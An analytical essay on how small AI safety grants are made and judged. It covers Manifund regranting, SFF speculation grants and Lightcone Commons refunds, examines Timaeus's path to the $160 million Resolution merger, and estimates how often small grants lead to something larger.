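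A regrantor also has to consider why a project still needs money. Suppose 100 projects apply to a large foundation and 20 of them are good. The foundation funds 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. That leaves 68 projects, of which 4 are good, so the share of good projects falls from 20% to about 6%. Choosing well from those 68 takes much better judgement than choosing from projects the foundation has never seen. Nanda had this problem, called adverse selection, in mind when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*. He wrote that the project had slipped through the cracks of the funding system and that there was no adverse selection.

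The calculation assumes that foundations turn projects down because they are weak. Manifund points out that foundations decline some to protect their own reputations, which is little evidence of the projects' quality. Becker looked for work that was too small or politically awkward for others. At least two of his eight recipients had, as he understood it, been more or less passed over by Open Philanthropy. An outsider can't tell whether the reason was weakness or reputation, and a regrantor usually can't either unless the foundation explains its decision.

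Regranting is attractive because regrantors have local knowledge, but this also means they fund people they know. Manifund treats Hubinger's link to Timaeus as a model of a good regrant, though a critic could describe it as a mentor paying his former student. Two of the four regrantors who supported Lightcone in the 2025 cycle mentioned a connection. One of them, Lauren Mangla, gave $50,000 and said that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects. These disclosures are public, so readers can give the grants less weight.

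The sharpest complaint came at the launch, when an anonymous commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, the partner of Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, was receiving $50,000 to give away despite having little experience. Chen, by then married to her, replied that they each held such a budget mainly to test their own website, and that he had consulted advisers before hiring her. Other readers thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for a test. Weinberg later became one of the four early backers of Timaeus, which Manifund counts among its best grants. That is evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't settle whether she should have been given the budget.

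### Getting the money back

Lightcone Commons and SFF let individuals make quick grants between rounds and then use the next round to judge them. On the Commons these are direct grants, and *Lightcone Commons* gives the rule for one of $10,000. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first $10,000 of that money goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the rest.

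Suppose a grantor with a $100,000 budget gives a project $10,000. If the round then allocates $60,000 to the project, $10,000 refills the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $50,000. The project's total is $60,000, the same as without the early grant, but some of the money arrives sooner. If the round allocates only $4,000, the grantor presumably gets that $4,000 back and the project keeps its $10,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays at $90,000.

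Grantors who predict well can therefore keep making grants. A grantor who starts with $100,000, spends the whole budget before every round and gets half of it back each time will eventually give away $200,000 (100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 and so on). At 80% the total is $500,000, and at 90% it is $1 million. Funders can also top up the budgets of grantors who found something excellent, and partly refund grants that narrowly missed the round's cut. Funders decide whether to review each grant themselves, have Lightcone's staff go through a checklist or let the money go out immediately. Direct grants were to be limited in the first round, but Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will later get some money within two weeks.

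The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) speculation grants work differently, although people often describe them as a refund. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) lists about 40 grantors, or speculators, with a combined budget of about $20 million. The programme began with about $4 million. If an organisation has received a speculation grant of Y and the next round recommends a total of Z, SFF pays a further Z − Y, or nothing if Y is larger. So far this matches the Commons, and the project with an early $10,000 and a recommendation of $60,000 again gets $50,000 more.

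The speculator's budget is replenished separately, based on how the round's recommenders value the money already given. They value each dollar relative to the best dollar in the round, so a $10,000 grant valued at 66 cents per dollar is worth $6,600. Jaan Tallinn then chooses a sum for settling all the speculation grants in that round, and the software divides it in proportion to these values. If his sum is three times their total, the speculator gets back $19,800. If it equals the total, the speculator gets back $6,600 and their budget shrinks, even though the recommenders agreed with the grant. When the speculator is also a recommender, SFF leaves their own scores out of this calculation.

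Both rules reward people for predicting what the later evaluators will like. That helps with speed, but it gives people little reason to support projects the evaluators are likely to overlook, which is where local knowledge is supposed to help. SFF says speculators are free to fund such projects if they accept a smaller budget.

A commenter on Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* raised a more serious worry, that speculators could gain by making grants likely to do harm. A $10,000 grant might have a 10% chance of settling at $300,000 and a 90% chance of doing harm and settling at zero. It would return $30,000 on average, so a speculator who wants a larger budget should prefer it to a safe grant that returns $10,000. This incentive exists as long as a harmful grant reduces the speculator's budget no more than a useless one does.

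More speculators make this worse because any one of them can act alone. If all 40 looked at a harmful project and each had a 5% chance of wrongly supporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%, compared with 46% for the twelve recommenders considered earlier. Funders in the next round can refuse to add money, but they can't take back what the project has already received.

### How often the round agreed

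Of the 88 entries in SFF's 2025 table, 82 had already been awarded a speculation grant, with a median of $40,000, about the size of an average LTFF grant. Seven got exactly $10,000, and SFF then recommended between $28,000 and $336,000 for each of them in the round, so under the Commons' rule all seven grants would have completely refilled the grantor's budget.

These early grants came to $7.67 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid out $6.15 million of this, which fell within the amounts the round later recommended. Another $0.59 million, or 8% of the total, exceeded the recommendations for seven recipients. For example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000 against a recommendation of $85,000, and the Center for AI Safety had received $433,911 against $289,000. The rest of the $7.67 million was still pending or depended on matching donations.

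On these figures the speculators predicted the round very well, but the figures overstate their accuracy. The 8% covers only organisations in the table. The round considered about 120 proposals, and nearly all of them needed a speculation grant to get in, so about 30 probably had early money but no recommendation. The excess also appears to leave these out.

At least five of the nine recommenders whom SFF named in 2025 were also speculators, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares. SFF excludes their scores when it adjusts their own budgets, but they still help decide how much the organisation gets. Some of the agreement between the early grants and the round therefore comes from the same people making both decisions.

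The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received the early grant normally required for evaluation. A $10,000 grant may therefore show only that a speculator thought the proposal was worth evaluating. The grant is still useful to small organisations because most get the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

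### New versions in 2026

Manifund now also invites people to regrant their own money if they have at least $50,000 to give. These donors choose their own grants, so Manifund mostly provides administration. Many US donors keep their charitable money in special accounts that can usually pay only registered charities. To fund a travel grant or a researcher's living costs from such an account, they need to go through a charity. Manifund acts as that charity, signs the agreements and sends the payments.

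It also handles investments and loans, which can be much larger than its usual grants. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the fund AISTOF, invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon and lent $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. Together, these deals total more than half of what all the regrantors gave away in the 2025 cycle. Proceeds normally return to the regrantor's account to be used again, so a repaid loan works a little like a reimbursed direct grant.

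The AI researcher Leo Gao launched a programme of microgrants. By the time Manifund described it, he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work. He asks for unusual and ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and says he wants no "academia grantspeak". Manifund handles the logistics and treats the programme as a trial for a wider plan, in which employees of AI companies would fund part of their own regranting budgets.

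A $1 million round on the new platform grantmaking.ai is meant to help smaller projects that existing funders neglect. Its organisers, Matt Brooks, Anton Makiievskyi and Melissa Samworth, also want to build a public directory of AI safety projects seeking funding. Applicants can copy over a Manifund proposal with one click. The first three reviewers are Kidd, Abramovitch and Gavin Leech, all Manifund regrantors. The round adds money and another way to apply, but it offers little to applicants these three have already turned down.

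Manifund has a wish list of 34 regrantors for its own 2026 programme, though not all of them have agreed. It would like to give each of them $50,000 if it raises $2 million. About 15 have been Manifund regrantors before. Others work at AI companies, in policy or as investors, and four founded or led projects that early Manifund grants supported. Becker gave two of those four, Long and ChinaTalk's founder Jordan Schneider, some of their first outside money. Choosing successful grantees as regrantors gives budgets to people with proven judgement, but it also keeps those budgets within a circle of people who have funded one another.

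In 2025 Manifund mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers because they already had money to direct. It now wants some from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, because professionals also come across grants too small or too strange for their employers. Longview, for example, rarely considers grants below $200,000.

The more ambitious $5 million plan would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 newer ones. The larger budgets partly address Becker's finding that $50,000 was too small to attract ideas for new organisations, but the newer regrantors would still get that amount, which is half the 2025 starting budget. The starting budgets add up to $4 million, which would leave about $1 million for topping up whoever makes the best grants.

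## From a first grant to a large organisation: the case of Timaeus

Manifund's best evidence for small early grants is Timaeus, a research group that Evan Hubinger and three other regrantors first backed in 2023. Three years later, three of its four founders were helping to set up Resolution, which has $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) estimates a 53-fold return on Timaeus's first year of donations. The public record is unusually detailed because Manifund publishes each donation and Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland has reported on his projects, including those he dropped.

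### What Timaeus studies

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the network makes few errors on its training data. Many settings of the weights do this about equally well, yet some of them behave very differently on anything new. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of which settings training tends to reach, and so of how a trained model comes to behave as it does. Its central formula gives each possible solution a score, and the theory favours the lowest:

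score = n × error + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, log is the natural logarithm, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complicated the solution is. If the weights can change a lot without affecting what the network does, λ is low.

Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a more accurate one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50 (invented figures). The lower score wins. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores 179 and the accurate one 445, but with 100,000 examples the crude solution scores 11,115 and the accurate one 10,576. The lead changes at about 43,000 examples, and researchers call this kind of switch a phase transition. Timaeus' 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, describes a model that learned to solve regression problems and moved from a simple general method to a more complicated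 one that fitted its training data better.

The group's agenda, developmental interpretability, is to look for such changes during training and study what structure forms inside the network when they happen. This might let researchers notice a harmful trait while it is forming, or measure how easily further training would undo a model's safety training.

### Who paid, and when

In the summer of 2023, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and the mathematician Daniel Murfet asked for money on Manifund to find out within six months whether the agenda was viable. They had just run a conference on the theory for about 40 people in person and 140 online. They received eight donations, ranging from $45 to $100,000.

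| When | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Six-month test of the agenda |
| Late 2023 | SFF | $455,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 | Four applied projects |
| 2024 | SFF | $343,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses |
| 2025 | SFF | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching funds | General support |
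| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $160 million | Resolution, the merged organisation |

The two 2023 grants and about $1,450 from other donors on the site make up the roughly $600,000 that Manifund uses as its starting point. The table omits money that Timaeus received from the Long-Term Future Fund, Jueyan Zhang's fund AISTOF and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Manifund counts a further $2 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

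The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also recommended $513,000 for Timaeus in 2026, plus up to $316,000 in matching funds. Timaeus probably applied before it announced the merger in June. Resolution says Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder, so it is unclear what will happen to the SFF money.

### How each grant led to the next

The team used the first grant to look for phase transitions, as it had promised, in two kinds of model that other researchers had already studied, and it produced a paper on each. Hoogland (2026) called the project a major success in his final report, though the team had not yet sorted the weights by their role in each transition, as it had planned. Manifund considers the agenda's main idea about phase transitions validated. Timaeus was a little more cautious in its 2024 proposal, explaining that larger models develop in stages, which the same tools can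 detect, rather than through the same sharp transitions.

Hoogland told Manifund that the grant let the team start months earlier. Because the grant was public, other funders could also see who was backing the work and why, and he is "pretty sure" this played a significant role in winning the SFF grant. This is his impression, and he gave it to a funder that was using his story to raise money. SFF gives no reasons for its grant. The team had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal on Manifund, and Manifund concedes that the later money would probably have come anyway. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus, in which everyone thought it was obviously good but nobody knew who should spend their budget on it.

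By mid-2024 Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and enough money to last until the end of the year. It asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to run four applied projects for eight months and received 12% of that, enough for about 29 days. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and supported the request, praised the team's execution and distinctive vision, but wrote that he had not evaluated the research in depth and that other elegant theories of neural networks had turned out to explain little. If Timaeus's theory failed too, he expected the team to notice and change direction. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's office space.

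According to Hoogland's closing report, the team never attempted one of the four projects as planned and did not build the backdoor detector promised in another, though other researchers later completed a similar project. A third became a position paper and a continuing line of work. The fourth, on testing whether a model has understood a task or memorised the answers, went ahead in partnership with AISI. The team did not publish it as planned, but some of its ideas went into a later paper that AISI funded. Grants from AISI, SFF and Coefficient Giving kept the group going.

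This looks like money below the threshold, since the grant was far too small for the original plan and the team changed it. But the project the team prioritised brought it into regular contact with the people it later merged with. Resolution describes working together as one of the main reasons for the merger. That working relationship seems a better case for the small grants than the 53-fold figure, which doesn't account for it.

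Open Philanthropy's grants of January 2025 were the first on a much larger scale. *Timaeus* (2025), published by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, justifies them in one sentence, saying that Timaeus uses the theory to understand how training data and a model's design determine its behaviour in new situations, which could lead to valuable applications in alignment. The 2024 proposal works out at about $193,000 per full-time person a year, including computing and overheads. At that rate, $1,557,000 would have funded 6.5 people for about 15 months.

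The merger brought together Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme called the Alignment Project. The new organisation launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Two weeks later Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist, announced a change of name because a start-up was already using that name. Earlier, at OpenAI and DeepMind, Irving had helped establish the standard method of training models on human feedback.

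Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the researchers need. In its public account of the grant, Coefficient Giving describes a new organisation led by Irving that will scale up rigorous alignment research, and doesn't mention Timaeus or singular learning theory. Its published reasons concern a leader and a general kind of research, whereas a year earlier, in 2025, it had funded a particular theory under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

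### The 53-fold return

Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and calculates that this is 53 times the $599,700 raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had spent.

Manifund calculates a return from the money Timaeus raised by treating it as a start-up whose donors bought shares in its future impact. It assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year, so raising 53 times as much in a year implies that it was worth 53 times as much.

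But this leaves out dilution. When a start-up issues new shares to raise money, earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Suppose Timaeus sold 15% of itself each year. The 2023 donors' stake would fall from 15% to 12.75%, then 10.8%, then 9.2% after the 2026 sale. If $32 million bought 15% in 2026, Timaeus would be worth $213 million and the 2023 donors' stake $19.6 million, a 33-fold return. The regrantors' part would be worth $4.7 million, less than their programme had spent. This one grant would repay all of the programme's spending only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% a year.

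Manifund's method is also unfair to its own regrantors because it pools their money with SFF's $455,000 as if both had paid the same price. An investor who invests earlier usually gets a lower price for taking more risk.

The 20% share matters even more than dilution.

| Share of Resolution credited to Timaeus | Amount | Return by Manifund's method | Return with 15% dilution a year |
|---|---|---|---|
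| 5% | $8 million | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | $16 million | 27-fold | 16-fold |
| 20% | $32 million | 53-fold | 33-fold |
| 50% | $80 million | 133-fold | 82-fold |

Manifund calls 20% conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus. Resolution names seven founders, four of them from Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons suggest a much lower figure. The right figure depends on how much less Irving's group would have received without Timaeus, which only the foundation could say. A more cautious estimate would also leave out the conditional $52 million. Twenty per cent of the base alone gives a 36-fold return before dilution, and the regrantors' stake then falls just short of the $5.2 million.

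By Manifund's count of its grants from Coefficient Giving, plus SFF's, Timaeus raised up to $3.8 million under its own name in 2025, about six times its 2023 total. Most of the 53 therefore comes from the merger.

Larger problems come from using later funding as a stand-in for results. A start-up's share price eventually depends on its profits, but a grant to Resolution is a cost, and its size reflects salaries, computing and the funder's budget. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Dividing the return of 53 by that sixfold growth leaves about 9. This correction is crude, but it shows how much of the return might have come from the funder having more money. Resolution's launch plan, which Timaeus's founders helped to write, says that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment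 theory, which included Timaeus, has yet affected how developers build the largest models.

If there was an 80% chance that SFF or someone else would have paid for the start without the regrants, the regrantors can claim about a fifth of what followed. Their return then drops from 53-fold to 11-fold, or to 7-fold after dilution.

In the other 80% of cases, the regrants let Timaeus start earlier. Timaeus spent roughly $640,000 a year in its first 15 months, so at that rate starting three months earlier was worth about $160,000 of research, slightly more than the regrants cost. Manifund values early starts much more highly because it expects a few months to matter enormously once AI companies automate their own research. That argument would be strong if Timaeus's earlier start had also brought Resolution forward by three months, but Resolution attributes its timing to recent advances in AI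 models' ability to do mathematics and run experiments, which would have happened at the same time anyway.

Manifund also picked this case after it had succeeded, and suggests that it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. A fund that expects a few successes to make up for the rest can reasonably judge itself by its best grant if it counts all its spending, and Manifund does compare the stake with its whole budget. Still, the case is weak evidence about a typical regrant. Manifund's average grant is about $15,000. Timaeus got more than nine times that from four people, and it already had a plan, a past conference and a well-known mathematician. The example is better evidence for first grants big enough to employ several people for half a year than for many $5,000 grants.

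Manifund would like early donors to be able to sell their stakes. In the market it imagines, the regrantors would have sold theirs at the merger and used the money to fund new projects. A commenter on the post suggested a simpler rule, in which a large funder's grant first repays whoever funded the project early. Under that rule, Resolution would have repaid the regrantors $143,200, less than 0.1% of its grant. This would avoid the argument about shares but, like the refunds on Lightcone Commons, it would mainly reward small funders for predicting what a larger funder will support.

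### The agenda inside a larger organisation

By 2025 Timaeus had enough money to pay its staff for at least a year, and in January 2026 it was recruiting researchers and engineers, with bases in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. The posts were hourly contracts, so its position may not have been very secure. Still, it had probably reached critical mass before the merger, and a large funder's grant had got it there.

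The agenda had also spread beyond one group. Gleave gave Timaeus some credit for popularising the study of how networks change during training, and pointed to a team at EleutherAI, another research non-profit, that had taken it up. The 2023 proposal had predicted that developmental interpretability would become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 people work full-time on this area, which is wider than singular learning theory. That is at most about the size of one large non-profit, since Resolution alone wants 40 to 80 staff within two years.

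Resolution's plan lists five research areas:

- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves;
- learning theory;
- heuristic arguments, which estimate what a model will do without testing every case;
- game theory;
- the study of the personas that models take on.

Singular learning theory is one of three approaches under learning theory. According to the plan, the founders want the others because their theory may show when to intervene during training but not what behaviour to aim for, and it "cannot itself provide the full picture". Scalable oversight might supply the missing part. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, likewise described the new organisation as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets.

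An equal split of the full $160 million would give each area $32 million, which matches Manifund's 20%. Singular learning theory would get a third of that, about $11 million over several years, which is more than Timaeus ever raised. But Resolution has published no such split, and it expects to begin with only some of the five areas, depending on which research directors it can hire. If the theory disappoints, the directors can move people to other work. That is sensible for the researchers, and Gleave had wanted them to be ready to change direction, but it also means that the $160 million cannot count as money raised for the agenda.

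Timaeus was always likely to join a broader effort, since it expected to work on a broader agenda over time when it announced its launch in 2023. Resolution argues that a large organisation is useful because theorists now need a lot of computing power, good engineers and security strict enough for AI companies to share their newest models, which small non-profits would struggle to provide separately. It also expects ideas to mix faster within one organisation than between groups that compare notes every six months. The drawback is that the work once had at least five funders and now mostly depends on one organisation with a single funder.

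Resolution does not plan to hire early-career people who need much mentoring, and its founders admit that this may hurt them. Hoogland was close to that position himself when Hubinger, who had mentored him, backed his first project. In its launch plan, Resolution said only that it might explore regranting. After the grant, it set aside a small part of the $108 million base for regranting to good alignment research elsewhere and to shared services that it relies on. It has not said how much, but one per cent of the base would pay for seven grants the size of Timaeus's first.

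Hoogland already advises on grants of this kind. In 2026 he recommended that Jueyan Zhang fund a small project on steering what a model learns during training, and Zhang did. Hoogland disclosed that he had employed the project's researcher at Timaeus.

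## How often small grants lead to something larger

Timaeus is the largest success that Manifund claims for its small grants, but Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) both name others. A small grant can lead to a growing research agenda, a growing organisation or a good job for the recipient. Often it leads to nothing that an outsider can see, and funders rarely list those cases, so estimating how often small grants work requires counting all recipients.

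### The successes that Manifund names

In its appeal for the 2026 programme, Manifund describes five successes besides Timaeus. One of them combines two grants, one to Neuronpedia and one to the researcher Joseph Bloom.

| Recipient | Regrants | Funding before that | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | None | An organisation grew |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Not stated | A person moved into a good job |
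| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | None for this work | An organisation grew |
| ChinaTalk | About $38,000, 2023–24 | No outside funding | An organisation grew |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Not stated | An agenda gained a standard test |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2 million | An organisation grew |

Neuronpedia is the clearest case of a first grant leading to something larger. It began as an idea for a game and became open-source software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to examine the inside of neural networks. LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jueyan Zhang's fund AISTOF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants have supported it since.

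Bloom had already worked independently for six months, and the regrant paid for six more. He released SAE Lens, a software library for interpreting neural networks, and worked with DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). But in 2023 he had a strong record and a recommendation from Neel Nanda, and another donor on Manifund's site gave him a further $25,000, so he might well have found funding without the regrant.

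A year after Joel Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, about 280 times the grant. That multiple is higher than the one Manifund claims for Timaeus, mainly because the grant was so small. Eleos carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model, Claude Opus 4, which examine whether a model might have interests that matter morally. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", but he was already an expert with contacts at AI companies, so at most it stopped him from taking a job that led elsewhere.

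ChinaTalk already had 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year when Becker and Evan Hubinger gave it regrants worth about another year's budget. This let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. By 2025 it had about 51,000 subscribers, and it now has five full-time staff and money from three larger funders, including Coefficient Giving. Becker thought other philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise on China and feared the politics. If he was right, few others would have funded ChinaTalk, so the regrants probably made a real difference.

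The WMDP benchmark is a set of about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a regrant to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants to write the questions. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, now use the questions as their standard test. A shared measure of progress helps people work on an agenda together, so this grant may be the best example after Timaeus of a regrant that helped an agenda, although work on unlearning began before the grant.

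Apollo Research grew from eight people to around forty, but Manifund's regrants came after larger funders' grants and made up only about a seventh of Apollo's early funding. Manifund admits this makes the case less exciting, but still estimates a tenfold return because it believes Apollo's new company raised about $20 million in 2026.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's successes

LTFF's list is much less detailed. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal names seven grantees who stand out to her as great:

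- Manifold Markets, a prediction-market website;
- AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research;
- Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety;
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and experts debated the chances of catastrophe;
- David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy, who research AI safety;
- the training programme MATS, then called SERI MATS.

She gives no sums or dates and doesn't say which of them would have struggled without LTFF. Granted AI, a grant-search site, reproduces a list of four LTFF grants with "outstanding outcomes", without naming the recipients. One grant paid someone a six-month salary to start an organisation that assesses cybersecurity and alignment risks. The description fits Palisade Research, for which SFF recommended $1.13 million in 2025, but the list doesn't confirm the match.

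MATS has probably had the widest influence of Bergal's seven. Jesse Hoogland trained there before he co-founded Timaeus, and Marius Hobbhahn did interpretability research there before he co-founded Apollo. So two of Manifund's successes owe something to a programme that LTFF had helped fund. But LTFF was not its only funder, and Bergal doesn't say whether it was the first. In 2023 MATS raised another $190,000 on Manifund from eight sources, including $150,000 directed by Tristan Hume of Anthropic.

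Several funders can also claim the same success. Bergal counts Manifold Markets as one of LTFF's great grants. Manifund, which shares a founder with Manifold, credits ACX Grants with getting the site off the ground and says an offer from a Future Fund regrantor started Manifold's seed round. All three funders may have helped, but adding up each funder's successes would count one company three times.

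### Counting everyone else

No public database records what became of each grant. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made by all its funds between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can filter it by fund, date, recipient and size to find people who received more than one LTFF grant, but it doesn't show money from other funders or whether a project closed.

Manifund's list of regrants from spring 2025 to mid-2026 allows a partial count. Grouping the 146 grants by project gives 88 projects.

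| Grants to the project | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 58 | About $480,000 |
| Several, less than three months apart | 25 | About $1.17 million |
| Several, spread over three months or more | 5 | About $330,000 |

About two-thirds of the projects received a single grant, and the median for these was about $5,000. Most of the others received several contributions at roughly the same time, which is closer to sharing a cost than to following up a success. Only five received money over three months or more, and one of those was Lightcone Infrastructure, an established organisation. The best example of a small funder building on an earlier grant is Becker's funding of AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI. Becker gave it $25,000 in June 2025 and a further $72,000 over the next six months.

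These figures are weak evidence of how often grants fail. At least six of the 58 single grants paid for someone to attend one event, with nothing to follow up. Other recipients may have moved on to larger funders, and some grants are too recent to judge.

The 2023 grants are a better test because three years have passed. According to Manifund's review of that year, 54 projects received grants totaling about $2.01 million. The comparison below is between those grants and the successes Manifund named in 2026. It excludes the WMDP benchmark because its grant came in January 2024.

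| Outcome by 2026 | Projects funded in 2023 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An agenda grew | Timaeus | 1 |
| An organisation grew | Apollo, ChinaTalk, Long's work (now Eleos AI), Neuronpedia | 4 |
| A person moved into a good job | Joseph Bloom | 1 |
| Not among the named successes | All others | 48 |

That is 6 successes out of 54 (11%), or 9% without Apollo. The six projects received about $550,000, or 27% of the money, though some of ChinaTalk's share came in 2024. Timaeus could also count as an organisation that grew, but counting it twice would inflate the total.

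The true rate is almost certainly higher than 11%, because the 48 other projects include MATS, which has grown, and Lantern Bioworks, a company that now sells a genetically modified mouth bacterium meant to prevent cavities. A few of the 54 projects also received no money from regrantors. In its first weeks, Manifund reported that independent donors alone had funded a $6,000 alignment theory project. Including such projects probably distorts the rate for regranting only slightly.

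The success rate is very different for Becker's first eight regrants. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he writes that most of the recipients later received significant funding from others. Only two of the eight, Long and ChinaTalk, appear among Manifund's successes. One recipient had not yet claimed a $2,500 grant. The success rate is therefore 25% if recipients must appear among Manifund's successes, and over 50% if any significant later funding counts. Becker doesn't say how much is significant, and a few thousand dollars might be for the researcher who got $1,500 to write an explainer.

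When grants are assessed also matters. When Becker wrote his list, ChinaTalk was the only recipient without significant money from elsewhere. Manifund now presents it as a hit, so it would have been wrong to count it as a failure after a few months. Some of today's successes may also look worse in five years.

Organizations rarely announce that a project has ended, but Arkose, which introduced machine-learning professionals to AI safety, did. It had individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025 and reports that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. It applied to all the major funders of AI safety fieldbuilding and several minor ones, then closed because none of them provided enough money. It isn't clear whether Arkose ever received small grants, so it can't be counted as a case where small grants led to nothing larger. Still, it closed despite evidence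 of some success, so a project's ending doesn't necessarily mean it failed. Arkose also reports receiving little or no feedback from funders, which made it hard to know what to change.

### Sempere's review of two LTFF rounds

The closest thing to an outside audit covers LTFF grants that are now more than seven years old. Sempere (2021, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*) tried to assess every grant from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient and compared the results with what one could have expected from the grant. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

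| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. Part of him found that disappointing, though he thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Of the 23 grants he assessed, 11 (48%) met or beat his expectations, and those 11 received about 40% of the money. The rate could be as low as 39% (11 of 28) if the six unclear grants and the five he skipped all failed, or as high as 79% (22 of 28) if they all succeeded.

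The grants with very little information were also the largest on average. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A quick search is therefore likely to miss some successes, particularly research that circulates privately.

Sempere published only two of his assessments in full. One covered a $39,000 grant to Miles, whose videos had averaged about 20,000 views each before the grant. The nine videos Miles made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming LTFF gave a similar grant each year, and rated the result better than expected. He noted that Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, and that views matter only if some viewers become researchers or donors, which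 Sempere couldn't measure.

The other was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. But the case for Kocherga was much the same as three years earlier, so the grant had paid for survival rather than growth. Sempere's successes can therefore include grants that led to nothing larger, and his 48% doesn't measure the same thing as Manifund's 11%.

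Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better. He suggests a pattern in which people start for free, prove they can do the work, and get paid later. Manifund's successes fit this pattern well. Bloom had six months of independent research behind him, ChinaTalk had thousands of readers, and Timaeus's founders had already run a conference. In the model of seeding described earlier, funders pay for a first attempt to learn which agendas are good. These recipients had already provided much of that evidence at their own expense. The drawback is that only people with savings or a flexible job can afford to start for free.

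His review is one person's quick judgement, and he kept the full version private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks. Commenters also told him that the LTFF of 2018 was quite different from that of 2021. The April 2019 round was also unusual. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and eventually gave $875,150 to 21 recipients.

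### Good projects that were poor regrants

Manifund has also published doubts about some of its own grants. In 2025 Manifund's Jesse Richardson picked three regrants that he thought were poor fits for the programme, worth $550,000 in total:

- $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a pilot of a confidential benchmark;
- $250,000 from Hendrycks to AI Frontiers, a publication run by his own organisation;
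- $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management.

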